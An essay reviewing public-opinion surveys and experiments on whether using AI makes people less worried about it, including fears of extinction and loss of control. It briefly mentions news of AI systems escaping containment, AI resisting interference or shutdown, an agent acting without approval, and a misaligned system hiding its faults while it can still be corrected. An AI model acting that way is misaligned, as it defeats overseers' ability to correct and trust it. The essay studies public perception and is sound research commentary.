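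These figures don't rule out the possibility that using AI makes individuals less pessimistic. Users might be less pessimistic than non-users in every age group, while something else makes young people as a whole more pessimistic. For example, a 24-year-old who uses a chatbot every day but can't find a first job might be more pessimistic than a retiree with a pension who has never used one, but less pessimistic than another 24-year-old who avoids AI. The figures do show that any calming effect is weak enough for a person's age or income to hide it.

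### Knowledge is a different matter from use

The Rutgers team tested whether people who use AI a lot also know more about it by asking respondents whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. Daily users scored 49%, close to the overall average of 48%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. If respondents had to choose one answer or the other for every statement, random guessing would have scored about 50%.

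Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, commented that using AI seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. That may be right, but a survey taken at one time can't show it, because confident people may be the first to take up AI.

One reason for the poor scores may be that people who use a chatbot mostly see its answers. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) presented 960 Americans with scenarios in which a fictional chatbot called Waso failed. Participants were widely aware of faults that are visible in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of faults that come from developers' decisions, such as how a company collects its training data. A lawyer who checks a chatbot's citations will soon learn that it invents some of them, but she won't learn how its developer trained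 it or what tests it passed before release. She would need to know those things to judge whether a more powerful system might pursue aims of its own.

In most of the studies in Tully, Longoni and Appel's *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. When 301 people online were asked to guess, 64% expected the opposite. In one study, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, such as image generators and writing assistants, and then took a 17-question test of AI knowledge. Those with lower scores had used the tools more often. The correlation between score and use was about -0.28, which is fairly strong for this kind of research.

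Careless respondents could account for part of the link between knowing less about AI and reporting more use of it. Somebody who clicks at random will fail the test and also claim to use tools that few people use. People who did badly on questions about history, biology, geography and literature also reported more AI use, which fits this explanation. But the link with AI knowledge remained when Tully and colleagues controlled for general knowledge.

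The researchers attribute this pattern to awe. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem without ever having been in love tend to find AI magical, which makes them want to use it. This explanation fits another of the team's experiments, in which the pattern reversed for tasks that people don't think require human feeling, and those who knew more about AI were more eager to have it do the work.

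Tully and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people and found that those who scored lower on a 17-question test of AI knowledge were more afraid of AI, although they were also more interested in AI products. Participants rated four fears: that AI will make us lose our humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete, and leave people unable to connect with each other. Five more correct answers went with a fear rating about 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale. That corresponds to a correlation of about -0.11, slightly stronger than the average link that Allum's team found between science knowledge and favourable attitudes.

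This result supports the deficit model on knowledge but undermines a common assumption about use. A person can be fascinated by AI, use it constantly, understand it poorly and be rather afraid of it. Awe might contribute to both the attraction and the fear, since something that seems magical also seems hard to predict. The result is consistent with the finding that daily users worry less, because the correlations are so weak that many people could use AI a lot, know little about it and not be afraid at all.

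### When knowledge goes with more worry

Said, Schumacher and Huff, in *The Influence of Medical and AI Knowledge on Risk and Benefit Perceptions*, also found, among 750 people, that those who knew more about AI saw less risk and more benefit in its medical uses. This was true whether the researchers tested people's knowledge or asked them to rate it themselves. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, report that an earlier series of German studies by Said's group had the same result.

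The pattern did not fully hold among experts. The AI experts in the sample saw fewer benefits than laypeople and students of AI did, and people with medical expertise saw more risk. There were only 11 AI experts, so their answers are very weak evidence, but the 66 medical experts provide stronger evidence. A radiologist has seen the consequences of a missed tumour, and so has more reason than a computer scientist to ask what happens when the software is wrong.

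Two further studies linked knowledge to a less favourable view of AI. *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (2026), a survey of 981 American adults, found that people with higher science literacy had more negative opinions of AI. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, *Public Perceptions of ChatGPT*, by Lee, Chung and colleagues, found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

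*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, a Dutch survey of 3,915 people, found a similar split between use and familiarity. Respondents who said they were more familiar with things like deepfakes and algorithms saw more risk in automated medical decisions (an effect of 0.07 standard deviations), while those who asked chatbots about their health saw less (-0.11). Both effects come from a single analysis that accounted for use and familiarity together. People's ratings of their own skill with AI had no significant link with perceived risk. Hardly anybody in the sample asked chatbots about their health, so the finding of lower perceived risk depends mostly on a small and probably unusual minority.

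Studies probably disagree about the effect of knowledge partly because researchers counted different things as knowledge. Knowing about AI can mean having heard of a danger, such as deepfakes, or understanding a mechanism, such as how a program recognises tumours. Understanding the mechanism may reassure people that no magic is involved. Science literacy is more general than either, and may go with a habit of doubting grand promises. A study that measures only one of these provides little evidence about the other two.

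People who have heard more about AI can also be more hopeful about it without being less fearful. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 20% expected a positive effect, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. The shares expecting a negative effect were almost the same, at 39% and 41%. People who had heard more were more hopeful mainly because fewer of them were unsure.

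Only 25% of those who had heard nothing at all about AI expected a negative effect, and half were unsure. This group had just 127 people, so its percentages could be off by about 10 points, but it was clearly not the most fearful. If the public were pessimistic simply because it knew too little about AI, this group should have been the most pessimistic.

### Fear of extinction and loss of control

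*Are the robots taking over?* (2024), a paper on perceived existential risk from AI, proposes that people's knowledge of AI and their closeness to it help determine whether they see it as a threat. It ends with a framework for reducing that perception so that people can embrace AI more confidently. However, few surveys report fear of extinction or loss of control separately for people who use AI and people who don't.

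Anthropic's survey comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Integrated users were less worried than the public about AI going rogue, as they were about everything else. For job loss, 54% of daily users at work were worried, compared with 70% of non-users, so daily users were 16 points, or about 23%, less likely to worry. The gap for rogue AI may not be the same 16 points, because fewer than half of all respondents worried about it, leaving less room for a difference. If daily users were also 23% less likely to worry about a harm that worried 40% of non-users, about 31% of them would worry about it, a gap of 9 points. The true gap could be larger or smaller, and a selection effect could account for some or all of it.

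Tully and colleagues asked whether people feared that AI would turn against humans, which is close to misalignment risk. But they averaged the answers with those about the other three fears, so the study can't show whether knowledge reduces fear of a hostile AI in particular. People who knew less might have scored higher mainly because they were more afraid of people losing touch with each other. Answers to the four questions were closely correlated, though, which suggests that people who feared one outcome usually feared the rest.

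*What's scaring people about AI?*, written by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans. The study covered concern about people gradually handing over more and more control to AI systems, and about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, which the study said could end all life on earth. People's ratings of their own knowledge of AI did not predict their average concern across 16 issues after controlling for age, gender, education, politics, religion and several other traits. Self-rated knowledge also had no correlation above 0.15 with concern about either superintelligence or the loss of control.

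A weak link could still exist, because a sample of 403 is more likely to miss than detect a correlation of 0.08, the average that Allum's team found for science knowledge. Only one participant claimed to have no knowledge of AI, so the study provides almost no evidence about complete beginners. Ten participants called themselves experts, including four who chose "world class". It seems unlikely that 403 people from a recruitment website included four world-class experts, and the Rutgers quiz gives good reason to doubt that people who say they understand AI know much more than others.

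The superintelligence question also mixed misuse with misalignment. The description that Travis M. reproduces begins with one person using a superintelligence to control the world, then turns to whether anybody could control such a system at all. A participant who ticked "extremely concerned" might have been worried about a dictator or about a machine that resists being switched off.

Everyone read that description just before giving a rating. It explains, for instance, why an AI with the goal of making money would try to stop people from interfering with it. So even participants who had never come across this argument had it fresh in their minds. In an ordinary poll they would not have, and people who already knew the argument might have stood out as more worried.

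## Opinion over time and across countries as AI use spreads

Researchers can get better evidence on whether people become less worried as they start using AI by repeating a survey over several years, comparing countries, or following the same people as they take it up.

### Concern in the United States since 2021

The answers to Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement now span six years. The table combines them with figures for ChatGPT use from Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*.

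| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | Use ChatGPT, 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% | 33% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | 21% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 4% | 19% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% | 18% | 44% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023, when concern went from 38% to 52%. Hands-on use can't have caused much of it. Among people aged 65 and over, concern rose by 16 points in that year, but only 4% of them had used ChatGPT. Even if ChatGPT had made every one of those users newly concerned, it would explain only a quarter of that group's rise. Most of the others who became concerned were probably reacting to something they had heard or read.

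Since 2023, ChatGPT use has more than doubled while overall concern has stayed the same. (Pew changed the wording of its question about use in 2026, so the latest increase is approximate.) Concern did change within age groups, rising by 13 points among adults under 30 and falling by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, whose use almost tripled. Whether using AI appears to raise or lower concern therefore depends on which age group is studied.

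Some of the change among young adults comes from declining excitement rather than new fear. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

Other surveys also find that AI use has grown, but they disagree on how common it is. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% felt that they were becoming too dependent on it for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most users also described benefits, such as learning new things. Using AI can evidently give people reasons to worry as well as reasons to relax, although none of the worries reported here is about a catastrophe.

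### Worried countries and hopeful countries

Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July 2026. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

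People who used AI more often generally trusted it more and worried about it less. But Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Diego-Rosell also said that the direction of cause is unknown, so people who worry less may choose to use AI more often.

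Any calming effect of using AI is limited in the United States. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), a French technology site's report on the survey, gives the share who worry about AI as 74% of all Americans and 68% of those who use it daily. If a quarter of Americans use AI every day, which is roughly what Pew found for chatbots, about 76% of the rest must be worried, a gap of 8 points. Americans who use AI daily are still slightly more likely to worry about it than Canadians who had heard of AI, 64% of whom were worried.

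In Singapore, 46% of people used AI daily, the highest share in the survey, and 77% of those who had heard of AI expected it to help their country, compared with 36% of Americans. Across the 37 countries, positive feelings about AI tended to be more common where more people used it. This pattern fits the deficit model, but the worried Western countries are exceptions to it.

The paradox arises partly from what Gallup counted, since worry and hope can both be common in the same country. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes a survey of 47 countries in which 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so many must have been both. That would explain how the Netherlands can rank near the top for worry while people there still have more positive feelings than negative ones.

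The same survey found that 39% of people in advanced economies trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. People in advanced economies also reported less AI training and literacy. A defender of the deficit model could argue that people in advanced economies worry more because they know less, but the survey relied on people's own accounts of their knowledge, and the Rutgers quiz showed that such accounts can be unreliable.

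Comparing countries is also difficult because a question that makes sense in one country may confuse people in another where few have used AI, as Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Diego-Rosell suggested that people may also react more negatively to AI where stress and worry are already widespread. This could apply to Palestine, regardless of how much people there know about chatbots.

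Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. In a survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of those who were online less often. Age could explain much of the Greek gap, since people who are online almost constantly tend to be young.

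Opinion has also moved in different directions as use has grown. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes Americans as becoming more negative about AI even as they find more uses for it. In Japan, ChatGPT's and Google Gemini's shares of users each rose by 15.5 points in a year, and trust rose too. Walker (2025) reports in *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* that attitudes across 21 countries were becoming more positive as use rose by ten points to 48%. Walker is a Google executive, and Google commissioned that survey with the pollster Ipsos, but the Japanese figures suggest that attitudes do improve as use grows in some places.

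### How worry can rise although users worry less

AI users worry less than non-users, yet worry has grown as AI use has spread. An invented country of 1,000 adults shows how both can be true.

| | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100, of whom 20 worry (20%) | 900, of whom 360 worry (40%) | 380 worry (38%) |
| Five years later | 500, of whom 220 worry (44%) | 500, of whom 300 worry (60%) | 520 worry (52%) |

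Users are less worried than non-users in both years, by 20 points and then by 16. But worry has risen so much in both groups that the country as a whole is more worried, even though half its people now use AI. The spread of use alone would have lowered the share of people who are worried from 38% to 30%, so worry rose more within each group than the 14-point national increase suggests.

The rows could also describe two countries in the same year. People would be more worried in the country where half use AI than in the one where a tenth do, even though users worry less than non-users in both. So the greater worry in Western countries doesn't contradict Gallup's finding about frequent users. Something else about those countries may make both users and non-users more worried.

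### What may have pushed worry up

People may worry more because AI systems have become more capable. A programmer who watches a chatbot finish a day's work in ten minutes learns something she couldn't have learned from the weaker chatbots of 2023. But people in Singapore and Canada can use many of the same systems, so greater capability can't by itself explain why Canadians are so much more worried.

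Job fears fit the recent American figures better. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71%. The next table gives the percentage-point change over those two years for each age group in the Pew data.

| Age | Use ChatGPT | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +18 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +28 | +8 | +4 |
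| 50–64 | +20 | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | +13 | +5 | 0 |

Concern grew more in age groups whose expectation of job losses grew more, while growth in ChatGPT use shows no such pattern. Four age groups are too few to prove much, and a hard job market for young people could have raised both their concern and their expectation of job losses. Job fears also can't easily explain the 2023 jump, which was as large among people of retirement age as in any other age group. These fears are not limited to the West. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism about jobs in a separate survey of 37 countries.

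Gault suggests two other causes, both more directly related to catastrophic risk. Company insiders have repeatedly told Americans that AI could end all life on Earth, and news outlets have reported that AI systems escaped the environments meant to contain them. Such reports could well frighten people, but Gallup finished its interviews in July 2026 and Pew in June, so the warnings of that autumn came too late to affect either survey. Politics may also have contributed. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, while the Republican share fell.

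Warnings about extinction seem to have reached more people. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, has asked Americans, without mentioning AI, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

Each survey had about 300 participants from a recruitment website. With samples that small, the step from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% could not. The group calls its method rough, and some participants gave careless or inconsistent answers. Readers of its report objected that someone could know the arguments about AI and still think three other dangers more likely. The rankings are also a poor guide to how likely people think extinction from AI is, since two people might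 both put AI second when one gives it a 20% chance of causing extinction and the other gives it one in a million.

Even so, the share naming AI doubled after April 2023, while Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed. More people now seem to associate AI with extinction, and a poll about AI in daily life would not have detected that change.

### Following the same people

Repeated polls sample different people each time, so they can't show who changed their mind. In the invented country, 100 people used AI from the start, 400 started using it during the five years, and 500 never did. Two quite different histories would produce the totals above.

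| | Number who worry if use changes nothing | Number who worry if use calms people |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI throughout (100) | 20, then 34 | 20, then 40 |
| Started using AI (400) | 130, then 186 | 160, then 180 |
| Never used AI (500) | 230, then 300 | 200, then 300 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 380, then 520 | 380, then 520 |

If using AI has no effect on worry, worry rises by 14 points in every group, and a selection effect explains the whole gap between users and non-users. If using AI calms people, worry rises by only 5 points among those who start, compared with 20 among everyone else. A panel study, which questions the same people several times, can distinguish between these two cases because it records what the 400 new users thought before they started.

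In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed Dutch adults through four surveys between January and October 2023, asking how much ChatGPT would affect society and whether it would make society better or worse. Over those months, people came to expect an effect that was slightly smaller and slightly better for society.

The team also tested whether news coverage was frightening people. They collected 2,056 Dutch articles that mentioned ChatGPT, used software to rate how positive or negative each relevant sentence was, and estimated what each person had seen from the newspapers and news sites they used. They then predicted each person's opinion from their previous answer and the news of the past four weeks. Suppose two readers both give ChatGPT a 4 out of 7 in March, and one then sees much more negative coverage. If that reader's score is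 lower in the summer, the news may be responsible. A simple comparison of readers, though, might only show that pessimistic people choose more negative newspapers.

News exposure had no detectable effect on either opinion, but it did help people learn that ChatGPT existed. The model predicted that, among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, 54% of those with high exposure would learn of it by the next round, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

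This is weak evidence that alarming news does no harm to AI's reputation, because the coverage wasn't very alarming. The share of negative sentences fell slightly during the year, and an article about human extinction would have counted only if it mentioned ChatGPT. The team also measured people's reading habits only once, at the start, and didn't ask about catastrophe. Dutch people may have grown a little fonder of a useful chatbot while becoming more afraid of what might follow it. That would be consistent with the high level of worry Gallup found in the Netherlands three years later.

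Panel participants reported whether they had never heard of ChatGPT, had only heard of it, had tried it or used it regularly. But Dubèl and colleagues combined the last three groups, so their results don't show whether people's opinions changed when they started using it.

Nico Ehrhardt and colleagues at the Knowledge Media Research Center in Tübingen, Germany, designed a panel that suits this question better. They surveyed Americans six times about their use of AI, attitudes towards it and knowledge of it. In the final questionnaire, *AI Trends_Wave6*, users report how often they have used AI in the past two months, from "never" to "several times a day". It also includes questions for people who still don't use AI. The questionnaire contains no findings, but such answers would let the researchers compare new users' responses from before and after they started using AI, and compare new users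 with people who had not started.

Comparing the same person's answers over time rules out settled traits as an explanation. A lifelong love of gadgets can't explain why a man worries less in July than he did in March. But other things may have changed in the meantime. He may have moved to a company where everyone uses AI, and his new colleagues, rather than the chatbot, may have changed his mind. He may also have stopped worrying in May and started using AI in June as a result, and surveys in March and July would not show which came first. Dropout is another problem. The Dutch team recruited 2,216 people and, after dropouts and quality checks, had 750 left in the last round.

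The Tübingen panel also excluded anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it, which left out many of the people whose fears are in question. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten Americans who don't use chatbots think they are unlikely to start within a year. If a curious person worries less after trying a chatbot, that is poor evidence of how a call-centre worker who distrusts AI would react when her employer makes her use it.

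## Experiments that give people an AI system to use

Experiments that randomly assign some people to use AI avoid most of these problems, because enthusiasts and sceptics end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Several research teams have run such experiments, usually by giving participants a short session with ChatGPT.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran the experiment that comes closest to the topic of catastrophic risk, and report it in *Rage Against the Machine?* In July 2023 YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Everyone did three tasks: improving a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work, assessing how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The team encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not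 to. Both groups then answered the same questions. The survey took about 28 minutes in total.

| Statement | Agree, or think it likely, without ChatGPT | Difference in the ChatGPT group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19.1% | −2.7 (not significant) |
| I will lose my job because others have better technological skills | 9.2% | +0.2 (not significant) |
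| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 |

The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. Fear for jobs did not rise, and attitudes to AI became more positive, so the researchers were probably not looking for good news. The fall in the last row is also unlikely to be due to chance. The margin of error puts it between about 4 and 16 points, and if using ChatGPT made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about one in a thousand experiments.

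The fall is harder to interpret. People who agree that AI is "a serious threat to humanity" may be thinking of extinction, mass unemployment or widespread fake news. The question doesn't distinguish misuse from misalignment, and respondents didn't estimate a probability. The team also reduced a five-point scale to two categories, agreement and everything else. If many people were close to the boundary, small changes in their opinions could produce a fall of ten percentage points.

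The ChatGPT group also became more supportive of government help for workers. Support for state-provided training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Support for guaranteed jobs and for a decent standard of living for the unemployed rose by about 0.14 and 0.13, though chance could explain both increases. People in the group placed themselves a third of a point further left on an 11-point political scale. In the journal version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) claim an effect only on "activating" policies, those that help people adapt to new work. They suggest that users expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others might not.

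Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, but only 5,350 of the 34,211 people YouGov asked had one. Two-thirds of the participants were men and almost 80% had a degree. Only 30% used ChatGPT every week, and 23% never used it. When the researchers excluded frequent users, the fall in the last row was almost the same. Still, the experiment compares account holders who used ChatGPT that day with similar account holders who did not, so it is weak evidence about people who distrust AI and would never have opened an account.

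The timing is a bigger problem, because someone who has just used a chatbot to get through a tedious comprehension test will probably feel more kindly towards AI for a few hours. If half an hour of use permanently lowered fear by 10 points, and later sessions added to this, years of daily use would probably produce a much larger gap than the 16 points in Anthropic's survey. It seems more likely that most of the effect fades.

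### Whether the effect lasts

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang report an experiment from early 2023 and a later follow-up with its participants. They gave 453 professionals, such as marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks each. Before the second task, they told a randomly chosen half to sign up for ChatGPT and the other half to sign up for a text editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Access to ChatGPT cut the time people took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%.

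People in the ChatGPT group were initially both more worried and more excited about what AI would do to their occupations. Both effects had disappeared two weeks later and were still absent after two months.

Prior experience with ChatGPT may explain why this rise in worry seems to conflict with the British result. In Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT group, 68% had never used it before, while most of Haslberger's participants had already seen what it could do. A grant writer who sees a program finish her work in a few minutes for the first time learns something surprising about her job.

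Noy and Zhang's follow-up is good evidence that a first session has little lasting effect on attitudes, but much weaker evidence about the effect of continued use. After two months, 42% of the group that had been given ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. If using ChatGPT at work lowered worry by 16 points, this 15-percentage-point difference in use would make worry differ between the groups by only 2.4 points, which is too small to detect with a few hundred people.

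How people use a chatbot may also matter. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had people spend three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT in a laboratory. Using it made people more accepting of AI, especially when the researchers guided them to explore what it could do instead of treating it as a tool for a task. Exploration also encouraged "solutionism", the idea that technology will solve all major problems, and the researchers warn that use can lead to uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do in future. People who come to expect much more powerful AI have grounds to expect greater dangers as well as greater benefits, but an acceptance scale would not measure whether they do.

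A Danish study covers a longer period, though without random assignment. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,899 people about the benefits and risks of AI in healthcare. They asked them in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and again in 2024, when a fifth of them had used it. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who then used ChatGPT had decided by 2024 that the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 14% of those who hadn't. Among people who already had an opinion, ChatGPT users were no more likely than non-users to change sides.

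The first round of the survey also gives a rare direct measurement of a selection effect. In 2022, before anyone had used ChatGPT, 62% of its future users thought that the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of everyone else. Using ChatGPT therefore cannot have caused this 27-point gap.

Across the whole sample, the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits doubled to 6.7% in the same two years. Opinion became more negative among both users and non-users, but less so among users. This resembles the invented country where worry rises in both groups but users stay calmer. The participants were mostly in their sixties and about half had diabetes, so their views on AI in healthcare may not be typical.

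### Office assistants, agents and driverless cars

As people use AI at work, some of their worries can grow while others shrink. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. By the end, they found it less useful than they had expected. They mentioned concerns about accuracy and privacy less often, but concerns about jobs and skills more often. If Copilot had simply made people feel warmer about AI, as the affect heuristic would suggest, we would expect all these worries to shrink.

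The trial had no control group, and the employees also took training that covered privacy, which may have eased their worries about privacy more than Copilot did. Shoghli's team report that 40% of the initial sceptics became more positive and 68% of the initial enthusiasts became less positive. Some of these changes would have happened without Copilot, because people who give unusually high or low answers in one survey tend to give answers closer to the average in the next.

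AI agents carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, so using one is a different kind of experience. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday jobs, such as finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule and emailing a professor. Students trusted the agent least when it handled the email (3.1 out of 5), and this was also the job where they most wanted to approve its actions in advance (4.65). Checking which version of an assignment to hand in had higher stakes but didn't reduce trust as much, apparently because students could verify the result. They were bothered most when the agent acted without showing them first, even when they rated the outcome a success.

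Using agents might make some people more worried about misalignment. An agent that sends an email too soon isn't pursuing its own aims, but the experience is closer to losing control of a system than anything that happens when a chatbot drafts a letter. The study can't show whether using agents has this effect, because it measured trust in particular tasks and not what the students thought about AI in general before and after.

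Driverless cars are the one case in which the user's own life is at stake. In *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 30 people who had never been in a driverless car on a 15-kilometre driverless taxi ride through Guangzhou. Their trust in such cars rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) found a similar improvement in attitudes among 27 people after a ride in a partly automated car. In a survey of 8,567 Americans by the TBD National Center, a transport research centre, people who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone in one. This difference probably includes a large selection effect, because people who are afraid of driverless cars are less likely to ride in them.

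In these experiments, only Haslberger's question about a threat to humanity comes close to catastrophic risk. The other reported outcomes concern trust, acceptance, usefulness, healthcare, or worries about work and privacy.

### What people can learn from using AI

A person can discover within minutes that a chatbot is useful, and soon afterwards that it makes mistakes. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes interviews with 36 school pupils who had used the chatbot in class. Many said that after encountering hallucinations (falsehoods a chatbot presents as fact), they now used AI only for subjects they knew well enough to check. Questionnaires in the same study showed almost no correlation between pupils' attitudes to AI and their anxiety about it, so teaching pupils to like AI might do little to reduce their fears.

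What people learn about one answer or one chatbot may not change what they think of AI in general. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants who saw live warnings while chatting came to see the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots stayed the same. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that trust rose by 0.28 points on average after 60 people talked to a chatbot. However, the researchers asked about AI in general beforehand and about that chatbot afterwards, so the increase does not necessarily mean that participants came to trust AI in general more.

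Users also learn that a chatbot usually does what they ask, which may ease their fear of misalignment but not of misuse. A teacher who uses a chatbot to write quizzes never sees what strangers ask it for, and she can't try out systems that don't exist yet. If the chatbot is far more capable than she expected, she might reasonably expect its successors sooner and worry more.

### What uneventful use is evidence of

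Personal experience also reveals little about rare failures. Wang's team point out that all their taxi rides went smoothly and that two experimenters sat in the car with each passenger. But even a fairly dangerous human driver would complete nearly every 15-kilometre trip without an accident. A passenger can learn from a smooth ride that the car is able to drive, but hardly anything about whether it crashes more often than a human does.

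Even much longer experience can't rule out rare serious failures. Someone who has used a chatbot in 1,000 independent sessions without a serious failure can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about 0.3%. If the chatbot failed seriously in 0.3% of sessions, the chance of seeing no serious failures in 1,000 sessions would be about 5% (0.997^1000), and at higher failure rates it would be smaller.

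A failure rate much lower than 0.3% could still be alarming. If the chatbot failed seriously once in 10,000 sessions, this user would have a 90% chance of never seeing a serious failure, but a million people with 1,000 sessions each would see about 100,000 of them. The 0.3% limit also applies only to the system she used, in the ways she used it. A thousand requests to tidy up emails mostly repeat the same test, and they provide little information about next year's model.

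We can also calculate the effect on a person's beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. She also thinks she has a 5% chance of witnessing a serious failure over the next year if AI is dangerous, and a 1% chance if it is not. The table shows what she should expect in 1,000 imaginary versions of that year.

| | Sees a serious failure | Sees none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
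| AI is dangerous | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| AI is not dangerous | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

If she sees no failure, she is in one of the 986 versions without one. AI is dangerous in 95 of those, so her estimate should fall from 10% to 9.6%. If she sees a failure, she is in one of the other 14 versions. AI is dangerous in 5 of those, so her estimate should rise to 36%. Even if every further year counted as new evidence, she would need about 18 years in a row without a failure to bring her estimate down to 5%.

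The probabilities she gives to seeing a failure, if AI is dangerous and if it isn't, matter more than the number of years. A misaligned system might behave well for as long as people could still correct it. If she thinks a dangerous AI would do that, she should expect a failure to be equally unlikely either way, and an uneventful year should leave her estimate at 10%.

### Habituation and justified reassurance

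Habituation, the weakening of a reaction to something that happens repeatedly, may make people calmer than this arithmetic justifies. A window cleaner on his first day is very aware of the forty floors below him. A year later he hardly notices them, although what he knows about the danger hasn't changed. A fall would be just as deadly, and he may never have thought one was likely.

Something a little like this may have happened in Noy and Zhang's follow-up, where the effects on both worry and excitement had disappeared. The professionals had presumably not forgotten what ChatGPT could do, and many were using it at work, but they no longer felt differently about the future from the control group. The difference may also have disappeared because the control group had two months to hear about ChatGPT and try it.

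*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that people's sense that AI let them do more outweighed its errors and led them to use it further. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in one group than in its comparison group. Neither result is about fear of catastrophe, but people who depend on a chatbot or are fond of it have a motive to think well of AI.

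A defender of the deficit model can reply that many people start out with exaggerated fears, and that using AI rightly corrects them. The arithmetic supports this in some cases. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. He also thinks he would have a 60% chance of witnessing a serious failure within a year if AI is dangerous, and a 1% chance if it isn't. After a year without witnessing one, he should lower his estimate to 4.3%. The lower estimate is reasonable, not complacent, because he expected that a dangerous AI would probably fail where he could see it.

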